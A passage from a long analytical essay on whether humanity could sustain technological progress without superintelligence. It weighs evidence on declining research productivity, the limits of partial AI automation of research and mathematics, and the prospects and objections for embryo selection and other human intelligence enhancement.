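If a database records no references for a paper, the index gives it the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as also citing its sources. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reanalyzed 22 million papers and 2.9 million patents and found that such entries accounted for much of the decline. Removing them eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents. A manual check of a random sample found that most of these works did have references, which the database had missed.

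*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a statistical model that allows for missing references. Papers without recorded references score about 0.69 higher than others. After adjusting for that, papers from 1969 still score lower than papers from the mid-1940s, but only by about 0.013, which is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. A better reason to believe in some decline is that Park, Leahey and Funk also found authors using a less varied vocabulary, which missing references cannot explain. Most of this narrowing happened before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents. The earliest study listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the research, used the same index and also found a decline for American patents granted between 1977 and 2005.

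Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total number rose sharply. So if average disruptiveness really declined, it did so because ordinary work multiplied, not because there were fewer breakthroughs. This resembles Moore's law, where a growing number of researchers produced steady progress. The pattern gives no reason to expect a halt while the number of researchers keeps growing, but it suggests that breakthroughs would become rarer if that number stopped growing.

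### Getting more out of human researchers

Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher, so humanity could employ many more. If one person in a hundred did research, there would be ten times as many researchers, enough to offset 230 years of population decline at 1% a year. With a constant population, the increase would cut the wait for a tenfold rise in technology from 41,000 years to about 4,100. At a yearly risk of 0.001%, humanity's chance of surviving the wait would rise from 67% to 96%.

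The newcomers might be less able than the people who do research now, but many very able people never get the chance. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, 2020) found that among equally talented contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, those from poorer countries were less likely to become productive mathematicians. The Cold Takes blog post *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues that giving more people "a shot at being innovators" would probably increase innovation more, and for longer, than other remedies. The gain ends once everyone with talent has had that chance. Genetically enhanced people and AI systems could also add to the number of researchers, perhaps without such a limit.

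Better institutions would raise α, so each researcher would achieve more. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for longer and tolerates early failure, while the National Institutes of Health funds specific projects and reviews them more often. Howard Hughes scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists without that funding. Doubling α would halve the time a constant number of researchers needed to make the same progress. If the number of researchers shrank, doubling α would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 1.9 times today's level, but the basic pattern would stay the same in both cases.

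Research productivity fell over the period Bloom and colleagues measured, even though that period included the computer, the electron microscope and cheap DNA sequencing. Better tools do speed up research, but anyone who expects them to reverse the decline has to explain why the next ones will help more than the last ones did.

Early results from generative AI are mixed. According to *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025), researchers who use it publish more but tend to concentrate on established topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that there are at least five ways to measure research productivity and that they do not rise and fall together, so more papers per person may not mean more progress.

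A research workforce of constant size would double the level of technology in about 240 years, and could reach any level if it lasted long enough. The main obstacle is then the yearly risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1%, the workforce has a 78% chance of surviving until the first doubling, but only a 10% chance of surviving the roughly 2,300 years it needs to reach four times today's level. Reducing the risk of catastrophe is therefore more urgent than finding brilliant scientists if humanity is to do without superintelligence.

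### Why the figures cannot rule out a particular technology

Nobody has worked out what value of A a civilization needs before it can build a self-replicating probe. There may be no such value, because A is an average over everything an economy produces, and a country can become better at producing one thing without becoming better at producing others.

Computer chips show how misleading the economy-wide average can be. Over forty years of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. In the model, the number of researchers needed to keep growth steady rises in proportion to A^β. If A is the number of transistors on a chip, these figures imply a β of about 0.2. Had β been 3.1, as it is for the economy as a whole, the chip industry would have needed about four quintillion times as many researchers as it started with.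 Someone who used economy-wide research productivity in 1971 to forecast progress in chips would have concluded that the modern computer was impossible.

Measuring progress in percentages also makes it look harder. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on Bloom and colleagues' work, questions the use of proportional growth as the benchmark. By that benchmark, going from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor to 4,600 counts as the same progress as going from 10 billion to 20 billion. Each researcher now achieves about an eighteenth of what a researcher did in the early 1970s by this measure, but tens of thousands of times more when measured by transistors added to a chip. Percentages make sense for studying economic growth, but getting a probe or a cure to work takes a fixed amount of research, which human researchers will eventually complete if they keep adding to the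 total.

The model assumes that humans can make every discovery needed to reach maturity. In the model, every year of research adds something to A, however little, so enough years will add up to any amount. But if one of the discoveries required a thought that no human could have, more years would not help. Past productivity figures could not have revealed this obstacle, because they reflect only discoveries that humans did make. A might even keep rising for thousands of years after people had become stuck on that discovery, while they improved everything else.

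## What AI short of superintelligence adds to research

AI short of superintelligence could help science in two ways. Narrow tools remove a slow step from research, as AlphaFold did for biologists who needed protein structures. Human-level general AI would add researchers, because people could run as many copies as their computers allowed. New ideas could then continue even if the human population shrank.

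Extra researchers could greatly improve the outlook. In the growth model, a constant number of human researchers needs about 41,000 years to raise technology tenfold. The world has roughly nine million researchers. Nine billion AI copies, each as productive as one of them, would cut the wait to about 41 years, and at a yearly risk of 0.1% humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving that long. But this assumes that the copies can do everything a researcher does and that the billionth copy adds as much as the first. The second assumption is doubtful, because many copies would probably pursue the same ideas.

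### How much partial automation helps

If AI takes over only part of a researcher's job, people still limit the pace. Suppose that AI does a share p of the work on a project, and does it s times as fast as people did. The human part takes 1 − p of the original time and the AI part takes p/s, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Automating half the work can at most double the pace, even if the AI takes no time at all, because the other half takes as long as before. A superintelligence that has to wait for experiments is limited in the same way, but it would also take over the human thinking that weaker AI leaves to people.

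The table applies the formula to the tenfold rise in technology, again with a constant number of human researchers. The last two columns assume that the AI's share of the work takes no time.

| Share of research automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Years to a tenfold rise | Chance of surviving that long at 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 41,000 | effectively zero |
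| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 20,000 | effectively zero |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 8,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 400 | 67% |

Most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks. Raising the automated share of research work from 50% to 54% increases the maximum speedup from 2 times to about 2.2 times, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the maximum from 20 times to 100 times.

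This is why even a powerful narrow tool may have a modest effect on a whole field. AlphaFold made one step of biology almost instantaneous, but if that step were a tenth of a biologist's work, biology would speed up by only 11%. The formula probably underestimates such tools, though, because it doesn't account for the new projects they make possible. Nobody would have planned a study that needed 200 million protein structures when each one took months of laboratory work.

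### More code, few more releases

Programming is a good place to look for this effect because AI tools have spread further there than almost anywhere else and each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compares their later output.

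Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. By the formula above, completely automating 23% of the work of producing a release would have given the same 30% gain.

Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code before it goes into a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, more of one could not make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low enough that extra code is of little use until somebody checks it. In their model, as in the formula, unlimited automation of the early stages brings only a finite gain.

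The gain shrank again when the software reached its users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. Matching reduces but does not remove the bias that comes from developers choosing when to adopt the tools, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. Still, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, so the later tools have increased the total gain in releases.

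### An automated research intern

In AI research, OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every workday of human labor.

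If an agent's day were worth a researcher's day, OpenAI would have quadrupled its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly objects that the figure measures how much work the staff hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Other numbers from the company suggest a smaller gain. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before, but they also had much more computing power.

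OpenAI made these measurements itself, using an AI system to judge which tasks succeeded. It expects overall progress to lag behind them because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test that gave AI agents whole research questions. To find questions whose answers no agent could look up, the researchers used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote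 the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and assembling complete papers with almost no technical help. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

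The agents failed because of poor judgment. Both began with ideas much like the ones the human authors had started with, but dropped the most ambitious after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, many of which the human experts later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

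So AI may already recognize bad research better than it can do good research. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better agents, so agents' weakness at doing research might not last. But they cannot tell whether the reviewers were reliable, because both papers they reviewed were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

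Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own views about how to answer the questions and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, which concerned well-defined tasks, because these agents failed at the part of research that a person has already done before handing over such a task.

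### Hundreds of proofs

Progress has been much faster in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions the company's May 2026 announcement of an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and adds ten more results on long-standing problems. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a model it had not released.

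OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problems the model can't solve.

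Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof.

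A Lean proof may not confirm a paper's result either, because the formal statement may differ from the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen believes the Lean code still contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

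It is also unclear how much of that solution was the model's own. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, and said it then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the accusations.

On October 26, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles always grows exponentially with their size. Two of the people who proposed the conjecture are checking the disproof, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they insist taking part does not amount to certifying it. The same day, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five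 physicists study it.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve problems. Anthropic's proof passed checks by three independently written programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

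Matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers with n rows and n columns, is the clearest example of what such results do and do not contribute. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 the best known exponent was 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. OpenAI now claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. It argues by contradiction that a faster method would make it possible to check several lists for repeated entries in fewer steps than that task is known to need.

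If the proof holds, it settles one of the main questions in the theory of algorithms. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the Lean version of the proof covers only methods that never divide, a narrower claim than the paper's. The new lower limit would not make any computer faster. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2, and the two claims cannot both be right.

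### People as the slow part

Mathematicians now have trouble keeping up with new proofs. In her Superinteressante article *"Matematicalipse"?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved in October but could not follow the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Finding proofs has become very fast but understanding them has not, so the formula applies to mathematics too, if the aim is for people to learn something.

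OpenAI seems to have missed one important result. The abstract of the matrix multiplication paper also mentions that the number of steps a computer's logic circuits need to check whether every item in a list is different grows faster than the list does. Experts had spent decades trying to prove a limit of that kind. Outside researchers spotted the result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). One of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may matter more than anything OpenAI's models had solved before.

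The model had put the result in the abstract, where anyone could read it, so people were responsible for the delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence that AI still needs people to see which results are important.

AI should do best in programming, AI research and mathematics, because the work happens on computers and, in mathematics, a machine can also check the answer. A new drug or spacecraft engine needs physical tests, and someone has to decide which tests are worth running, which is where Kirgis's agents did worst. The mathematical results are therefore a poor guide to how fast technology as a whole will advance. The 30% rise in software releases is probably a better one, although it reflects tools that are already out of date.

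### Whether these systems are still short of superintelligence

If most of the proofs hold, OpenAI's model greatly exceeds the best humans at proving theorems. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires the same in virtually every field, and nobody has shown that the model meets it. His idea of a superintelligence confined to one domain also fits poorly, because the model is probably quite useful outside mathematics. IBTimes Australia calls it a frontier model, the industry's name for its most capable and usually general systems.

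There are some signs that the model can do more than find proofs. Root.cz reports that many of the new results use a shared framework from the geometry of tensors, which suggests that the model is producing general methods as well as answers. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions the model answered, and suspect that it generated them itself. If they are right, we can no longer assume that people will supply the questions.

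The best evidence that AI still falls short is its poor judgment in open-ended research, and OpenAI says its staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. But Kirgis and colleagues did not test the model that wrote the mathematics papers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would do on the same test.

The evidence so far suggests that today's systems fall short of superintelligence, though nobody has measured by how much. They are also not human-level general AI in any ordinary sense, because they are far above human level in one field and below it in others.

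The argument about necessity depends partly on what counts as superintelligence. People who think humanity needs superintelligence often suspect that some discoveries are beyond human minds. If a machine that is not superintelligent can find proofs that eluded mathematicians for fifty years, then at least some of those discoveries may not require superintelligence. A defender of necessity could answer that a machine this able at mathematics should already count as superintelligent, but that would remove most of the claim's content, since humanity would need only something it already has.

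### Choosing to stop there

A civilization that relied on AI short of superintelligence would have to decide not to go further, and that decision would get harder as its tools improved. The tenfold rise in technology would take about 2,000 years with 95% of research automated, but only about 400 with 99% automated. The additional tasks, such as choosing what to work on and recognizing a dead end, are close to what separates today's systems from a superintelligence.

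AI tools are also good at AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could help build its own successors. The company says the benefits of automated research do not make rapid self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue," and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choice. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called the same weekend for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

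A ban on more capable AI would leave the computers and automated researchers in place. People would have to keep them busy with other work, such as medicine or engineering, for as long as the ban lasted. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where staff could run it. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This was one company in one week, and it only moved work to weaker models, which may be what a cautious civilization would want.

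## How far human intelligence can be raised

In tests so far, AI agents have been good at the engineering side of research but poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. People still supply that judgment. A civilization that refused to build better AI could try to improve its judgment by making people smarter. Estimates of the possible gain range from a few IQ points to more than a thousand.

Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. On a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 32,000 above 160. An IQ score gives a person's rank relative to others, so someone with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

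### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can read the DNA of a few cells from each and add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants into one number, called a polygenic score. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Nobody changes any DNA, so the child is one the parents could have had anyway.

The average gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is

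expected gain ≈ E(n) × r × 15/√2 IQ points

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. E(n) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula includes √2 because siblings share much of their DNA, so the genetic variance among them is half the variance in the whole population.

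If a polygenic score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ (r) is √0.1, or about 0.32, and selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or 5 points. If the score explains 50%, r is 0.71 and the gain is about 11.5 points.

| Embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
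| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

The 50% column matches the assumptions of the best-known estimate, *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). According to Interweave Consulting (2016), a blog that discussed their table, they assumed that the predictable part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, so selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. Selecting from a thousand would only double the gain, and even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for an IVF patient.

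Real scores are weaker. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a startup that sells embryo scoring, advertised a gap of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, whereas a 2019 study had estimated about 3. By the formula, a 7-point gain requires a score that explains about 19% of the variance. The company reports the same figure for siblings, so its claim is at least internally consistent.

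In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from his newsletter The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the ceiling lower. Based on a 2022 study of siblings, he argues that no score built from common variants could explain more than about 14% of the variance in IQ within families, which would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 6 points. This 14% is closer to Nucleus's 19% than it looks, because Gusev's ceiling applies to results on short, noisy tests, while Nucleus adjusts for the noise to estimate underlying ability. The test Nucleus used has a reliability of about 0.6, so without the adjustment its 19% would be about 12%.

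The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, assumed that common genetic variants could explain a third of the variance in intelligence and calculated a limit of 9 IQ points. Informed estimates of the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos mostly fall between 3 and 12 points. Gusev notes that one person's score typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later.

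The result for any one child is also very uncertain. At the accuracy Nucleus claims, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the smarter sibling only about 64% of the time. Shortly before the September launch, an advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

### Repeating the selection

Much larger gains would need many rounds of selection. A human generation takes about 25 years, but scientists might shorten the cycle if they learned to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. They would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and pick again. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Iterated embryo selection*, this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of a human generation.

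If every round of selection worked as well as the last, picking the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds would add about 58 IQ points with a genetic score that explained 50% of the variance in intelligence, and about 36 points with one that explained 20%. Ten rounds would double both figures. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over 50 years, but thought that lab-made eggs and sperm could allow very large changes.

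There are several reasons to expect later rounds to work less well:

- Descendants of a few donors become more alike, so there is less variation left to choose from.
- Polygenic scores mostly rely on markers that sit near the variants that matter. Each generation reshuffles DNA, and the markers gradually lose their connection to those variants.
- Cells that spend a long time in culture pick up mutations, which no score based on ordinary people would catch.

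Gusev notes that in British data, the effects of genetic variants on a child's own test scores had a correlation of about −0.59 with the effects of the same variants through the parents. Taken literally, this means that variants which raise a child's score when the child carries them tend to lower it when the parents do, so gains from selection might partly reverse in the next generation. He thinks it more likely that the studies are confounded in some way nobody yet understands, which would also be a concern for a plan that relies on the same scores ten times in a row.

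Lab-made human eggs are still at an early stage. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs from skin cells and fertilized them, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The wiki entry cites forecasts that put a first birth between 2033 and 2036. Even then, iterated selection would require the process to work reliably many times over.

### Hsu's argument for a very high ceiling

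The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that existing human genetic variants could combine to produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He assumes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by a small and roughly equal amount, and that their effects simply add up.

If N variants are shuffled at random, the number of favorable ones a person inherits has a standard deviation of roughly √N, or 100 when N is 10,000. Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average in intelligence, so he would have had about 600 more favorable variants than the average person. But a person could in principle have thousands more, and Hsu estimates that someone with nearly all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

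That would be an IQ of about 1,600, but the figure ignores how common each variant is, a simplification Hsu acknowledges. Elsewhere in the same notes, he considers a more realistic example in which unfavorable variants are rare and an average person carries 1,000 of them. In that example, having 100 fewer adds three standard deviations, so removing all 1,000 would add only about 30 standard deviations. His estimate of 10,000 variants is also rough, because the noise in his data was larger than the signal.

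Even a ceiling of 30 standard deviations would allow an enormous increase in intelligence, and breeders have achieved changes on that scale in other species. After more than a hundred generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high and low strains differed by about 32 of the original standard deviations. Part of that gap came from the decline in the low strain, but oil content in the high strain was still rising. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens.

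Hsu gives good reasons to think that the effects of genetic variants on intelligence add up among ordinary people. The similarity of relatives' IQs rises roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, and additive models predict milk yield in dairy cattle well. He also notes that if unfavorable variants are rare, two people seldom differ at several interacting places in the genome at once, so interactions contribute little to the differences between them.

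However, geneticists have measured all these effects in people who carry hundreds of other unfavorable variants. Nobody knows what removing one would do in a genome that has almost none left. For example, if two variants slow the same chemical pathway, removing either might help a lot, but removing both might help only slightly more because something else then limits the pathway.

The same extrapolation fails badly for height. Hsu finds roughly the same genetic pattern for height as for intelligence. The standard deviation of height is about 7 centimeters, so a gain of 30 standard deviations would make a person almost four meters tall, and a gain of 100 would make one nearly nine. Bones and hearts would fail long before that. Brains may have more room to improve than skeletons, but additive effects within the normal range are not evidence of that.

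Health might also suffer well before any such limit. An encouraging paper from the screening company Herasight, with its abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, compared siblings and found that those with higher intelligence scores had less heart and metabolic disease and no substantial harmful side effects. But the company kept its algorithm secret, and because siblings differ by only a few standard deviations, the result can't show what happens at 10 or 20 standard deviations.

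### Editing genes and wiring brains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates research on human enhancement, compares many more methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so quite possibly nobody has reached it. He calls his summary of the methods a "table of made-up numbers", and his estimates are best treated as informed guesses.

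He thinks the method that will work is germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genes a child starts life with. He imagines laboratories applying ten standard deviations of selection to a polygenic score. A score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ correlates with it at only about a third, so this would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With a score that explained 20%, the same selection would add about 67 points. Gaining all seven standard deviations by selection alone would require a score that explained about half the variance, although children of exceptionally able parents would need less.

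Editing is another way to build such a genome. Hsu estimates that about 40 variants separate people who are one standard deviation apart in intelligence, so a gain of seven standard deviations would take around 280 edits of average effect. The only known babies from edited embryos were born in China after a 2018 experiment that targeted a single gene, and He Jiankui, who ran it, went to prison.

According to Benson-Tilsen, the main bottleneck is putting the right chemical marks on the DNA of a cell grown in a laboratory, which researchers do not fully understand how to do. In sperm and eggs, these marks control which genes switch on in the embryo. He thinks making the right genome is probably easier.

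Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But it is difficult to get editing molecules into enough brain cells, the molecules damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have finished their work by adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, which would give an average person an IQ of 130 to 145. Someone already at 160 would reach 190 to 205, close to Benson-Tilsen's goal, if people who start that high gained as much.

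Benson-Tilsen is less hopeful about brain-computer interfaces. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks it would take more than a million to improve problem-solving much. Neuralink's implant, which has about a thousand electrodes, lets paralyzed people control a computer, but that is different from making them think better. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, and nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help a brain reason. He would rather connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, since neurons can already use signals from other neurons. He dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as too weak to produce geniuses.

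### What biology cannot match

All of these methods leave the brain confined to the skull, while a machine can fill a building. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time, light in an optical fiber travels about 300 kilometers. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send signals across itself as quickly as a human brain does. Its chips could also switch billions of times per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second.

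The ability to copy skills between machines makes an even larger difference. When one machine learns a skill, its owner can give it to a million others in an afternoon, whereas even the child of two geniuses has to learn to read. AI developers can also build several generations of machines in a year. If human enhancement took 10 years to develop and the first enhanced children needed 25 years to grow up, the first enhanced scientists would start work in about 35 years, and the next generation would follow 25 years later.

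Enhanced humans would lose a race against a superintelligence, but if a civilization never built one, its scientists would only have to solve their problems before some disaster struck.

### What enhanced people could do

The benefits of raising intelligence depend much more on large gains for a few people than on small gains for everyone. Hsu cites a 1952 study in which the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists and found median scores around four standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 160. If every child gained 7 points from embryo selection, the number of people scoring above 160 would rise about 6.5-fold. If only one child in a hundred gained 50 points, it would rise about 80-fold.

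If progress depended entirely on such people, having 80 times as many of them would cut the wait for a tenfold rise in technology from 41,000 years to about 500. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity's chance of surviving the wait would be 60% instead of almost zero. This estimate is surely too generous. High scores seem to be necessary but not sufficient for great science, a bell curve may not describe such rare people accurately, and the new geniuses would need laboratories and colleagues. Even a tenth of the benefit would still matter a great deal.

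A gain of 50 IQ points would mostly produce more people like some who already exist, since millions of people have IQs above 150. It would not help if a discovery required a thought that no human could have. Gains of seven standard deviations or more might help, because they would extend the range of human thought. Von Neumann's colleagues reported that he thought on a different level from other Nobel-level physicists, and Hsu thinks some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person.

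If Hsu is right, the settlers could pass almost any barrier, but by then they would probably be superintelligent themselves. A person seven standard deviations above average would roughly match the ablest humans in history, but would not greatly exceed them in nearly every field, as a superintelligence would. Someone 30 standard deviations above average probably would. So enhancement supports the claim that humanity can do without superintelligence only below that level. Even at seven standard deviations, thousands of people as able as von Neumann could work together on a problem for centuries, which has never happened.

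### Objections to choosing children's genes

The medical objection to polygenic screening is that it doesn't yet work well enough to sell. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that clinics should not use it at present, even for disease, and that it should be used only in supervised research. ASRM (2026) considers selection for traits such as intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

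Other objections would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. Children cannot consent to their genes, though this is also true of children conceived without selection. If only rich families can pay, they could pass on a biological advantage as well as money. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that one patient paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose abstract appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, calls repeated selection in the laboratory "in vitro eugenics", a term that recalls how governments decided who should have children in the last century.

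Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* found that nearly three-quarters of American adults support screening embryos for disease risk, but only about a third support it for other traits. Persuading one parent in a hundred to screen embryos for intelligence would not require majority support, but the practice would have to remain legal.

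### Enhanced humans and AI alignment

Benson-Tilsen sees enhancement mainly as a way to solve AI alignment, the problem of giving advanced AI the right aims. He thinks that people alive today cannot solve it in the few decades available, so humanity should first create people who can. He rejects the objection that this takes too long, partly by arguing that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out", which enhanced researchers would provide.

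Whether enhancing children's intelligence would help depends on how fast ordinary researchers can make AI safer. In the earlier example, if ordinary researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, the best wait before launching superintelligence was 38 years, so enhanced children would grow up just as the work was ending. At 2% a year, the best wait was 117 years. But if enhanced researchers took over after 35 years and raised the rate to 10%, the best wait would fall to about 66 years, and humanity's overall chance of success would rise from about 85% to 93%.

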